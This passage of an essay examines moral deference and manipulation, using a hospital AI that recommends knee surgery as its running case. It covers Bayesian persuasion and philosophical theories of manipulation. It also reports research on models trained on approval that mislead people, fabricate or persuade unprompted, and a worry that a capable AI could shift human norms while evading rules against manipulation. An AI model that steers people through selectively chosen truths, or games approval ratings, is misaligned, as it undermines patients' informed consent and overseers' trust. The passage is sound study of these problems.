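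Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) starts from the observation that it seems fine to believe the museum is on the left because a stranger told you so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says it is. In later work, McGrath suggests that this is partly because we can't check moral advisers independently. We can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but we have to use our own moral judgement to assess someone's moral record.

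In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that the trouble with taking someone's word on a moral question is a lack of understanding. Someone who trusts a friend's judgment may come to know that an act is wrong but still be unable to explain why, or to work out what to do in a slightly different case. Hills thinks we should aim for this understanding, partly because acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an act right.

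David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that other people's interests can matter more than working out a moral question for yourself. Suppose you have to decide whether to support a war, and a friend's moral judgement about wars has proved more reliable than your own. If following her judgement lowers the risk of doing something terrible to others, you should follow it. If you refuse so that you can work it out yourself, you make other people bear that risk for the sake of your own moral development. Enoch can accept that you would be better still if you also understood why she was right.

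The same distinctions help with choosing a knee operation, though that isn't mainly a moral question. "Most patients climb stairs without pain after a year" is a medical claim that the hospital can check against earlier patients' results. Ruth can rely on it as she would on directions to the museum. "The replacement is best for you" also contains a judgement about how many months of recovery a few easier years are worth. The hospital's data can't settle that, and Ruth is normally a better authority on it than the system. She can take advice, but if she simply accepts the system's weighting, she gives up the part of the decision she was best placed to make.

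She is allowed to do that. Hills is concerned with acting well, and Ruth's decision about her own knee doesn't have to be admirable to be valid. Enoch's argument doesn't require her to defer either, since most of the risk is her own. It applies more strongly to Dr Lund. If the system chooses better treatments than he does, overruling it to exercise his own judgement would be a kind of vanity, and his patients would get worse treatment.

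But the argument depends on the system having a better record than Dr Lund on the question he is asking. A system that is good at predicting bed-days may be poor at choosing operations. If it has that record, he can say "I'm relying on the system here, because it has been right more often than I have." He can defend that reason with evidence and withdraw it if the evidence changes. Saying this is also more honest than repeating the paragraph about stairs as if he had worked it out himself.

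Ruth could similarly tell her daughter, "The hospital recommended it, and I trust them." This answer is less impressive than the one about the stairs, but it is more accurate if trust is what moved her. Her daughter could then ask whether the hospital deserves that trust.

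## Can true and relevant reasons be used to manipulate?

Whoever decides which true facts a person learns can steer her, even if she reasons perfectly. A hospital could try to deserve Ruth Adler's trust by making sure that its system never prints anything false or irrelevant, such as a remark about stairs when her building has a lift, but it would still have a good deal of power over her.

### Steering someone who makes no mistakes

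Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question. The judge would convict nobody with no evidence and 30% of defendants with complete evidence. The prosecutor can get her to convict 60% by how he designs the investigation, even though she knows he designed it for that purpose.

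Ruth's hospital could do the same. Suppose the knee replacement is the best plan for 30% of patients like Ruth, and she will approve it if she thinks there is at least a 0.5 chance that it is best for her. The system always recommends the replacement when it is best, and also recommends it in 3/7 of the other cases. If Ruth gets the recommendation, the chance that the replacement is best for her is

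$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

So she approves. If she doesn't get the recommendation, she can be certain that the replacement isn't best, and she declines. For every 100 patients like her, the results are:

| | No information | The system's rule | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the replacement | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Have it although it isn't best | 0 | 30 | 0 |
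| Miss it although it is best | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide correctly | 70 | 70 | 100 |

Patients approve twice as often under the rule as under full disclosure, but they decide correctly no more often than if the system had told them nothing. This is because thirty people who would have missed an operation they needed now have it, while thirty others have one they don't need.

The hospital chose 3/7 because it is the highest rate at which Ruth will still follow the recommendation. If the system recommended the replacement any more often, the chance in the formula would fall below 0.5 and she would ignore it. Her rationality protects her only by setting this limit. Her belief has to average 0.3 over all the messages she might receive, and it does, since it is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. Any spread of beliefs with the right average is possible, and the hospital picks the one that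 gets the most ticks.

The recommendation could consist of a single true fact. Suppose all the patients for whom the replacement is best live upstairs, and so do 3/7 of the other patients. The system only has to look up Ruth's address and print "You live on the third floor". This is relevant because living upstairs raises the chance that the replacement is best from 0.3 to 0.5. The approval rate is again 60%. A scan might have settled the question, but the hospital set the system up to check addresses instead.

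Ruth can limit this by being harder to convince. If she thinks an unnecessary operation is three times as bad as a missed one, she will approve only if the probability that the operation is needed is at least 0.75. The system can then recommend the replacement to only 1/7 of the patients who don't need it, and the approval rate falls to 40%. In general, if she requires a probability of $t \geq 0.3$, the hospital can get approval in $0.3/t$ of cases. Her caution makes the recommendation more accurate, but she still does no better on average than if she had declined without reading it, because the recommendation raises the probability only to $t$, where approving and declining are equally good for her.

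The result depends on several assumptions. Ruth and the hospital start from the same 30%, she learns nothing from anyone else, and she approves when she is exactly undecided. She knows the rule and knows that the hospital chose it to get approvals. The hospital can't change the rule or misreport the result after seeing her file. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this last assumption can be somewhat weaker. The sender may withhold some results, as long as the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. They think the assumption is realistic for clinical trials, for example, which researchers must register before they enrol anyone. Software that applied one published rule to every patient might also come close to meeting it.

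### If she doesn't know the rule

Ruth's hospital has published no rule, so she has to guess. If she assumes that the system recommends the replacement only when it is best, she will treat every recommendation as certain to be right. The hospital could then recommend it to everyone and get 100% approval, but only 30% of patients would decide correctly. They would have done much better with no information. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't commit to a rule never gains more than one who can, but their proof assumes that the receiver correctly anticipates what the sender will do, which a trusting patient does not.

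A suspicious patient creates the opposite problem. If Ruth assumes that the system recommends the replacement to everyone, she learns nothing from its recommendation and declines, even if she is one of the 30% who need the replacement.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an intermediate case, in which a central bank's report sometimes follows an announced rule and sometimes contains whatever the country's leader wants, and the firm that reads it can't tell which. Suppose Ruth thinks the system follows its announced rule with probability $x$ and otherwise always recommends the replacement. Even if the announced rule is full disclosure, a recommendation leaves her with a probability of $0.3/(1 - 0.7x)$, which reaches 0.5 only if $x$ is at least 4/7, or about 57%. If $x$ is lower, the hospital can't persuade her with any announced rule.

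An honest hospital therefore has its own reasons to let outsiders check its system. But a published rule guarantees Ruth only that following the system's advice won't leave her worse off than ignoring it. She will benefit from what the hospital knows only if the hospital chooses a different rule.

It is hard to say whether the hospital has manipulated the Ruth who knows the rule. She believes nothing false and weighs the evidence correctly, but the hospital selected that evidence to get her approval and left her no better informed for her own purposes. Philosophers would disagree about her case because they define manipulation differently.

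### What philosophers think manipulation is

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion and coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts the main definitions by what is wrong with the influence under each one.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and few patients would notice how the wording affected them. But the definition leaves out nagging, a standard example of manipulation, because a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone hides nothing.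 Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of subscriptions that companies make tiresome to cancel, since customers often know exactly what is happening to them. He also worries that if influence no longer counts as manipulation once someone exposes it, victims become responsible for preventing it.

Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of the standards for them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. The account fits Iago best, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The standard for attention matters most in Ruth's case, because a true sentence can make a minor point seem like the main one. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to this account. If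 Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, and he means it, she may give in without any false beliefs. Noggle (2025) replies that people who yield to such pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That seems right for some of them, but Tonya might sensibly decide that the friendship matters more.

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message that viewers don't consciously see makes them buy a drink. Hardly any everyday manipulation works like that, so a strict reading of the definition excludes guilt trips and flattery. A looser reading, which covers every non-rational influence, includes too much. Someone who dresses up for a date hopes to make a better impression than one evening's clothes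 really justify, but it would be odd to call this manipulation.

A more promising version is that manipulation subverts reason instead of avoiding it. Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks manipulators use our ability to respond to reasons to make us respond badly. We may then do something we have no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. One objection to such accounts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "reason" has many senses. For example, the paragraph about stairs might serve Ruth's health but distract her from her promise to her grandson. We would need to know which reasons count before we could say whether she responded badly.

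Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986) describe manipulation that works by pressure. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This isn't coercion, because the patient could have refused, but refusing would have been awkward. Not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

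On Klenk's view, an influence is manipulative if the influencer aims to be effective but doesn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. The manipulator is indifferent to whether the influence shows the person anything worth knowing. For example, a website may automatically test different designs and keep the one with the most sales. That design may trap customers even though the site's owner never wanted to trick anyone.

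The definition may cover too much. Klenk agrees that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation, but a candidate usually picks a suit because suits work. He could reply that the suit reveals a reason to hire her, since it shows she takes the job seriously. But she might have worn a clown costume if the employer liked clowns, and that still doesn't seem like manipulation.

### Good reasons as tools

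Several of these accounts imply that manipulation requires something to go wrong in the target's mind. Claudia Mills (1995), for instance, writes that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. If she is right, a hospital that offered only good reasons would not be manipulating anyone.

Moti Gorin argues that manipulators can offer good reasons. He defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and he adds that this need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. Suppose a sales representative who earns a fee for each knee replacement searches Ruth's file for anything that might get a signature, and mentions the stairs. The stairs are a good reason for the operation, and Ruth understands it, weighs it sensibly and agrees. But the representative chose that reason only because he expected it to work, and he would have used flattery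 or a false statistic if he had thought it would work better.

Mills could accept most of this description, since she also says that manipulators treat reasons as tools and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. She and Gorin disagree about whether using a good reason this way is still manipulation.

One objection is that nothing has gone wrong for Ruth. Dr Lund might have told her the same thing out of concern for her, and she would have made the same decision in the same way. It seems strange that she was manipulated in one case and not the other. Gorin's defender can agree that the decision is equally good but reply that it was less secure. If the operation had been wrong for Ruth, Dr Lund would have said something else, and the representative would have gone on searching her file. Her good decision depended partly on luck, like that of the man who left for his appointment on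 time because a stopped clock happened to be right.

Barristers also choose whichever honest arguments will persuade, and we don't usually call this manipulation, so the representative's behaviour can't be the whole explanation. The judge knows that the barrister is arguing for one side, and hears another barrister argue for the other. But Ruth may take the representative for an adviser, and she hears nobody argue against the operation.

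### Three versions of Ruth's paragraph

The accounts give different verdicts on three versions of the paragraph on Ruth's tablet. Every sentence in each version is true and relevant.

- Selective reasons. The hospital has told the system to describe only the advantages of the recommended plan. The paragraph covers stairs and pain and leaves out the months of recovery.
- Tailored reasons. Ruth has told the tablet that she dreads becoming a burden on her daughter. The paragraph includes the recovery, but it opens with how the operation could help her to manage alone, because the system predicts that this will move her most.
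- Reasons kept by training. The developers adjusted the system to produce the kinds of text that earlier patients approved. The sentence about stairs is there because sentences like it raised approval. Nobody chose it.

| Is it manipulation? | Selective | Tailored | Kept by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if Ruth couldn't easily find out about the omission | Yes, if she couldn't easily find out why it opens as it does | Yes, if she couldn't easily find out about the training |
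| Trickery | Yes, if the hospital wants her to overlook the recovery | Only if someone wants her to give her daughter too much weight | No, because nobody is trying to mislead her |
| Bypassing reason (strict reading) | No | No | No |
| Subverting reason (Renzo) | Yes, if the omission is meant to make her weigh her reasons badly | Only if the opening is meant to do so | No, because nobody intends it |
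| Deliberately failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes, if the hospital wanted whatever would work | Yes, if any effective opening would have done | No, because the failure isn't deliberate |
| Pressure | No | Not unless the text plays on her fear to make refusing hard | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes, if approval was the aim | Yes, if approval was the aim | Yes, if a purpose can exist without an intention |

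The hospital might defend the selective version by pointing out that every paragraph leaves something out, much as Sunstein defends choice architecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the case of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train. On his way to a job interview, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes, which he could have avoided.

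Tailoring is harder to judge, because a good doctor would also begin with what Ruth cares about, and a system designed to help her think could write the same opening as one designed to get her tick. Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The hospital could try this by giving the system a version of Ruth's case in which her worry counts against surgery, because she would need her daughter's help every day for three months afterward. A system that uses the worry to help her decide should then lead with it as a reason to hesitate. If the system instead opens with the stairs and mentions her daughter only in the last line, it was using her worry only when that helped to get her approval.

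The hospital couldn't settle any of these cases by checking the paragraph for errors. Klenk makes the same point about the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. On the hidden-influence view, a notice might change whether a case counts as manipulation, but the "Sponsored" labels on e-books suggest that it wouldn't help Ruth much.

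### How training on approval selects the reasons

The third version can arise from a common way of training language models, even if the manager is honest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. A hospital could use patients' ticks as the ratings.

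Suppose, as a simplified example, that the system starts by giving half of its patients paragraph A, about stairs, and the other half paragraph B, which also mentions the recovery. Both are true. Seventy per cent of patients approve after reading A and 50% after reading B. In each round, the developers weight each paragraph's share by its approval rate, so the ratio of A to B grows 1.4 times (0.7/0.5). After five rounds, 84% of patients read A, and after ten rounds 97% do.

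No step in this process measures which paragraph gives patients a better understanding of the operation, and the developers might never have read either. A fact-checker would remove false paragraphs, but the training would still rank the true ones by how many ticks they get. True sentences that put people off would become rare, as clumsy ones would, because they get fewer ticks.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for some time the best-known evidence that this happens in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. After training, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and the answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often depending on the type of reward, although the models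 had barely become more accurate. In one question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. People's comments suggested that the trained model was defending wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

These results now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, reports that Wen still defends the set-up as realistic. Chandna and colleagues dispute only this evidence. They think it is clearly true in theory that training on human feedback creates incentives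 to mislead people, and that this has also happened in commercial systems.

Later work gives better support, at least where the reward is for persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by rewarding them only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs. After training, the models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made more than four times as many fabrications per game. A hospital that rewarded only ticks would be doing something similar.

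Other training methods have had different effects. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model on examples of persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations of attitude change. Further training on preferences between answers had no measurable additional effect. So a hospital can't assume that every kind of feedback will make its system more persuasive.

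An AI system may also try to persuade people when no one has asked it to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that training a small model on harmless persuasive text made it more likely to try to persuade people without instruction, including on harmful topics. If a hospital bought a model trained to encourage exercise, the model might also encourage patients to have operations.

None of these experiments tested the case that matters most here, where a model can use only true and relevant statements. The fabrications suggest that the reward encourages models to say whatever earns it. If developers blocked false statements, the reward would probably still affect which true statements models choose and how they order them, but this would need testing.

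### Can a system manipulate if nobody meant it to?

Suppose training did select the sentence about stairs. The hospital's managers wanted a helpful system, the developers wanted satisfied patients, and the system probably has no intentions like those of a human manipulator. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks how we should judge influence that no identifiable human intention explains.

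One answer is that manipulation requires intent. We distinguish a guilt trip from an honest reminder by what the speaker is trying to do, and that difference seems to disappear when no one is trying to do anything. A very tall man may intimidate people just by standing near them, but he isn't manipulating them.

However, even human manipulators don't always know what they are doing. In an example from Kate Manne (2014), Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron (2014) argues that it is enough for manipulation to try to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. If Manne and Baron are right, manipulation doesn't require a plan to mislead. But Joan and Baron's reckless manipulator still have minds and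 aims, so these arguments don't show that software can manipulate.

Klenk tries to close that gap by appealing to function. A button that suggests the next video has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers intended. On this account, it is manipulative if revealing reasons isn't part of its function. This separates the stairs sentence, which is there because similar sentences got ticks, from the tall man, who did not become tall because height frightens people.

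Similarly, some orchids look and smell like female bees, and males try to mate with them. This resemblance evolved because the flowers that attracted more bees left more offspring. A process of selection can apparently give something the function of misleading without anyone intending it.

A critic could accept the orchid example but still deny that the orchid manipulates the bee, because it does the bee no wrong. Accusing someone of manipulation usually means blaming them, and it makes little sense to blame a flower or a piece of text. This may be why some philosophers prefer a weaker description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like".

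Another difficulty Klenk sees is that his view may make all generative AI manipulative. A language model trained only to continue text isn't trying to reveal reasons to anyone, but it isn't trying to change the reader's mind either, so it meets only half of his definition. It's less clear whether the definition fits most commercial assistants, which are also trained on human ratings. It may help to ask why particular features of the text are there. If developers had rewarded the system when patients could explain the operation's risks afterwards, a sentence that survived training would be there partly because it informs people. That wouldn't be true if they had rewarded the system only for getting patients to tick the box.

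Separating the quality of Ruth's approval from the blame for it resolves part of the disagreement. When a system selects its reasons for their effect on ticks, a tick is weaker evidence that the operation suits the patient, whether or not anyone planned this. The hospital can measure this effect without settling whether software has intentions. Blame, however, depends on what people knew or should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to assign it, which is to call a system manipulative when its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

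What people know can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose an engineer at Ruth's hospital notices that the system has almost stopped including recovery times, and she shows the managers that this began when they started training it on ticks. Until then, the managers may only have been careless. If they read her report and keep the system running because approvals have risen, they have decided to omit recovery times.

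## Why is there no complete account of manipulation, and what can be judged without one?

Suppose a health ministry asks Ruth Adler's hospital to certify that its system has never manipulated a patient into a knee replacement. To answer for every case, the hospital would need an account that sorts all influences on a patient's beliefs and aims as acceptable or unacceptable. The hospital also couldn't start by assuming which aims are good. If it could declare that mobility matters more than a quiet summer, any text that moved patients towards surgery would count as help.

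Existing theories conflict on whether Ruth's paragraph is manipulative, but that might only mean that most of them are wrong. A deeper difficulty is that patients often haven't decided what they want, and the text that informs them may also determine what they come to want.

### When the aims move too

In the earlier example of a hospital steering perfectly rational patients, the system could change only their beliefs. Suppose it can also change how much they mind each kind of mistake. The cautious patients initially think an unnecessary operation is three times as bad as a missed one. The system shows them a true story about a woman who turned out not to need her operation and was hiking again by autumn. They come to think the two mistakes are equally bad, so their threshold for approving falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the hospital can raise approvals from 40% to 60%.

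Out of every 100 patients, 30 now have an operation they don't need, and nobody misses one they do need. If each missed operation counts as one point of harm, 100 refusals would have caused 30 points. The unnecessary operations add up to 90 points by the patients' old weights, three times the harm of refusing, but only 30 by their new weights. If we ask the patients which weights to use, they will choose the new ones.

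Ruth's old weights may not have been the real ones. She may never have thought about the question before, and her answer might have changed from one day to the next. People also learn what matters to them from stories, and if her daughter had told her this one over dinner, we'd probably just call it a conversation.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone will find a definition of manipulation that solves this problem. He studies how to build safe motives into a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain. He worries that a system could respect people's norms at every step while gradually shifting those norms towards its own goals. A rule against manipulation would prevent this only if its definition held up against a very capable system looking for ways around it. He reviews the attempts he knows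 of and thinks none meets his needs.

### Comparing Ruth with another version of herself

An obvious test is to compare what Ruth wants after using the system with what she would have wanted if the system had done nothing. Max Harms proposed something like this in 2024 as a stopgap. He had no formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation, so his plan would penalise an AI for either. He admitted that this would discourage the AI even from talking to someone about the history of philosophy.

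Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that he meant only changes to a person's basic values, not to their plans. In Harms's example, an AI could change his plan to visit a shop by telling him it was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still didn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into an AI's motives.

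The distinction helps with some of what Ruth might read on the tablet. If she reads that her lift will be out of service until March, her plans change. It helps less if she reads that she'll need help washing after the operation. She may always have hated the idea of needing help and be learning that she will need it, or she may be discovering only now how much she hates it. Probably both are partly true, and she couldn't say how much each contributed to her change of mind.

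It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for systems that recommend content. People's preferences change anyway, so comparing users' preferences with their earlier ones would count ordinary learning as harm. Comparing them with what they would have been without the system requires deciding what would replace it, which could be random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Without the tablet, Ruth might have had a long talk with Dr Lund, or a leaflet in a corridor. Whether the same paragraph looks like an improvement or a distortion could depend on which of these it is compared with.

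Another proposal judges influence by what Ruth would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Influence is counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulation if it moves her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that the conclusion is well defined. Someone with infinite time might go mad, and reflection might not lead everyone to true beliefs. Ruth might also reach different conclusions depending on whether she thought first about her grandson or her walking holiday. And if only the conclusion matters, a lie that moved her towards it would wrongly count as counsel.

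A commenter on the post describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, meant to deal with this dependence on order. The system would consider the future Ruths that its possible actions would produce, rather than choose one ideal Ruth, and would act only if they approved on the whole. Suppose a series of stories could change the weight she gives to independence, the first by half a point, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth and so on, with each equally likely to raise or lower it. The possible future Ruths would then be spread evenly between one point below her present weight and one point above it. Their average is where she started, so the system would have little justification for pushing her either way.

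But if one powerful story would raise the weight by a full point, and no story would lower it, the average depends on how likely we assume she is to hear that story. At even odds, the average rises by half a point. Somebody also has to decide which future selves to leave out because they have gone badly wrong. The commenter acknowledges that both choices are difficult. Both choices also bring back the judgement about good and bad influence that the proposal was supposed to replace.

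### A system with no stake in the answer

Perhaps the fault lies in trying to lead Ruth to any particular conclusion. A system could give her relevant information without being designed to do that. If she changed her mind, it would be because of the information, not because someone had chosen it to change her mind.

Byrnes thinks this fits our ordinary idea of manipulation quite well, but he objects that a good explainer has to care what the listener ends up believing. He wants future AI to help people with difficult and unfamiliar problems, like a blunt expert who notices that the listener is confused and keeps looking for a clearer way to put it. Such an expert chooses words for their effect on the listener's beliefs, and what the listener wants depends partly on those beliefs.

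The methods of explaining and manipulating also look alike. A good doctor explaining a knee replacement simplifies, leaves things out, stresses what matters and chooses an order, and so does someone trying to get a signature. We might separate them by asking whether Ruth understands the operation better afterwards. But a system rewarded when patients understand is still being rewarded for producing a particular state of mind, so the hospital has to be careful about which state it rewards.

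A reply in the comments suggests that the AI could aim for Ruth to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular answer, which seems right for her case. If she understands the case for surgery and still refuses, the AI stops there. This would rule out a system that rewords the paragraph until she ticks the box. It isn't a complete account, because someone must decide which facts she has to understand, and a list of facts can also favour an answer. The hospital could at least publish the list and let people argue about it.

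Limiting the system's impact works less well, because the size of an influence doesn't show whether it was a good one. The idea is that changing a person's goals has unusually large effects, so a system that avoids large effects will mostly leave her goals alone. But if exercise would help Ruth as much as surgery, telling her so would be the most useful thing on the tablet, and it might change the next year of her life. A small, sly change of wording that tipped her towards the option she already favoured might have hardly any effect.

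### Leaving it to Ruth

We could give up on a definition and let Ruth judge the interaction. An AI could learn which conversations people in general, and Ruth in particular, regard as helpful and which they resent. Byrnes thinks this replaces the search for a definition, and worries that a system could gradually shift the judgements it was supposed to follow. The timing of the question also matters, since someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be glad it happened.

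One commenter accepts that the problem has no exact solution but thinks people can handle it well enough. You would tell the AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. In the commenter's example, an AI that likes pink ponies tells you it will keep presenting possible futures in ways that make ponies look good, and you can then allow or forbid this. Another commenter replies that a clever enough system could find an approach she wouldn't object to at any point in the conversation, even though she would have objected if someone had described the whole approach to her beforehand.

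The commenters also disagree about advance consent. One argues that an attempt to change people becomes therapy or coaching if they agree to it. Another points out that quite a few people who consent to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them. The second commenter holds that people who agree to therapy are predicting that they'll be glad of the changes, not consenting to everything the therapist might do. This seems right, and the same difficulty came up earlier over how much Ruth's advance consent to the system covered.

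Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users about their preferences over their future preferences. Facebook could ask how much time people would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The hospital could ask Ruth, before she reads anything, "May we open with your worry about your daughter, because patients like you are then more likely to agree?" She would probably say no. Asking her would give her a say in how the system influences her before it does so, though it wouldn't tell us what manipulation is. Carroll and colleagues warn that a company may have reasons to ignore the answers, and the hospital might too.

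### Does the ordinary idea rest on a mistake?

Byrnes thinks manipulation is hard to define because people intuitively picture free will as a starting point with no causes behind it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's, and say that Bob manipulated him. But the decisions Ahmed makes without being deceived also have causes, in his biology, upbringing and circumstances. The better an observer can predict a person, the harder it becomes to say which decisions started with that person. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see people roughly as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, as something that responds predictably to a push.

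He adds that whether people call something "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether they like the result. A book about making people like you can be called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but few people would buy it if the title included the word "manipulate".

Several commenters think Byrnes gives up on a definition too quickly. One describes manipulation without mentioning free will, as A saying false or partly true things that predictably give H wrong beliefs, which H then acts on in a way that serves A's preferences. Another notes that we can understand wanting something in terms of control, as when a thermostat reduces the gap between the actual and set temperatures. Byrnes answers that such descriptions are compatible with his view. He meant the point about free will to make readers doubt that a definition must exist, not to prove that none does.

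Byrnes's argument about free will seems to be the weaker part of his case. Compatibilists think an action can be free even though it has causes, and they distinguish between kinds of causes, such as a reason that Ruth weighed and a drug that someone slipped into her tea. But the first commenter's description of manipulation leaves out the hard cases. It requires false beliefs, and the patient who reads "You live on the third floor" may have none. It also doesn't cover a true story that changes what a person cares about. So the definitions still have the gap Byrnes found, even if he is wrong about free will.

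The researcher John Wentworth argues in the comments that a natural definition of manipulation probably exists. He reasons that any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and the parts working on them mustn't overwrite each other's goals, so any working mind must contain some solution to the problem of manipulation. Byrnes replies that human minds aren't made of such separate parts, because someone hurrying to dry a sweater still has in mind that she wants to look nice in it. Wentworth answers that people do lose sight of the larger goal. He calls his argument frustratingly non-constructive, because it doesn't supply the definition. Even if he is right, the solution may not apply to a hospital and its patients, who may not share a common goal as the parts of one mind do.

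### A concept without a definition

Philosophers with no interest in building AI have reached similar doubts. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, reviews the main theories of manipulation and suspects that no definition captures it. (He is not the Cohen who wrote about disclosing medical AI to patients.) He argues mostly by counterexample:

- Daphne wants Gabby to choose D instead of A, and Gabby has no preference between them. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, later to move to C, and finally to move to D. Gabby reasons well throughout, but Daphne has steered her from the start.
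- A man asks to go ahead at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". This is true and gives the other person no real reason, but research suggests that it works about as well for a small request as saying he's in a rush.
- A grumpy man tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market, because he doesn't want to talk. He has lied, but he hasn't manipulated anyone.

The photocopier should worry Ruth's hospital. A paragraph might persuade some patients just because there is a paragraph there, whatever it is about.

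Another pair of cases illustrates why a definition is hard to apply. David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, but he is really hoping she'll bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees manipulation if David approached Dina knowing that she was attracted to him, but not if she asked for his advice. David's motive and advice are the same in both cases, and we can't learn from any existing definition that it matters who started the conversation. We seem to need some sense of what is manipulative before we can use a definition.

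Not everyone will share these reactions, and some readers may think Daphne was merely patient. Cohen also accepts that a social concept may have vague edges, so a few counterexamples don't refute a theory. But in some of these counterexamples people are manipulated without reasoning badly, and in others they reason badly because of what someone said without being manipulated. A theory broadened to cover the first kind will tend to include harmless cases as well.

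In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) sets out his own theory, which treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten criteria. None of them is necessary, but a case that meets more of them is closer to a typical case. The criteria are the kind of intention, its intensity, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and a low baseline expectation of influence. We perceive which combinations count as manipulation, much as we recognise a family resemblance.

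On this theory, a paragraph that plays on Ruth's fear of burdening her daughter, so that the hospital can fill its beds, would be close to a typical case of manipulation. A sentence that survived training because earlier patients ticked the box after reading it would be less typical, because nobody intended it, though it may be just as hidden and effective. That seems to explain why people find the second case puzzling.

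It would be hard to apply in a hospital, though. Someone would have to judge each paragraph, and the patient's nurse and the surgical manager might disagree. The text also usually doesn't show why a sentence was included. Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same thing, which makes them difficult to separate. For example, a sentence about stairs gives Ruth both a fact and a picture of herself climbing them.

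Even if the hospital knew that it had manipulated Ruth, it might still not know whether it had wronged her, which is the question it most wants answered. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Cohen argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, the book that contains these chapters, that manipulation is not always wrong.

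### Four things to look for

Carroll and colleagues try to make the question more practical for AI. They identify four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on and find a gap in each.

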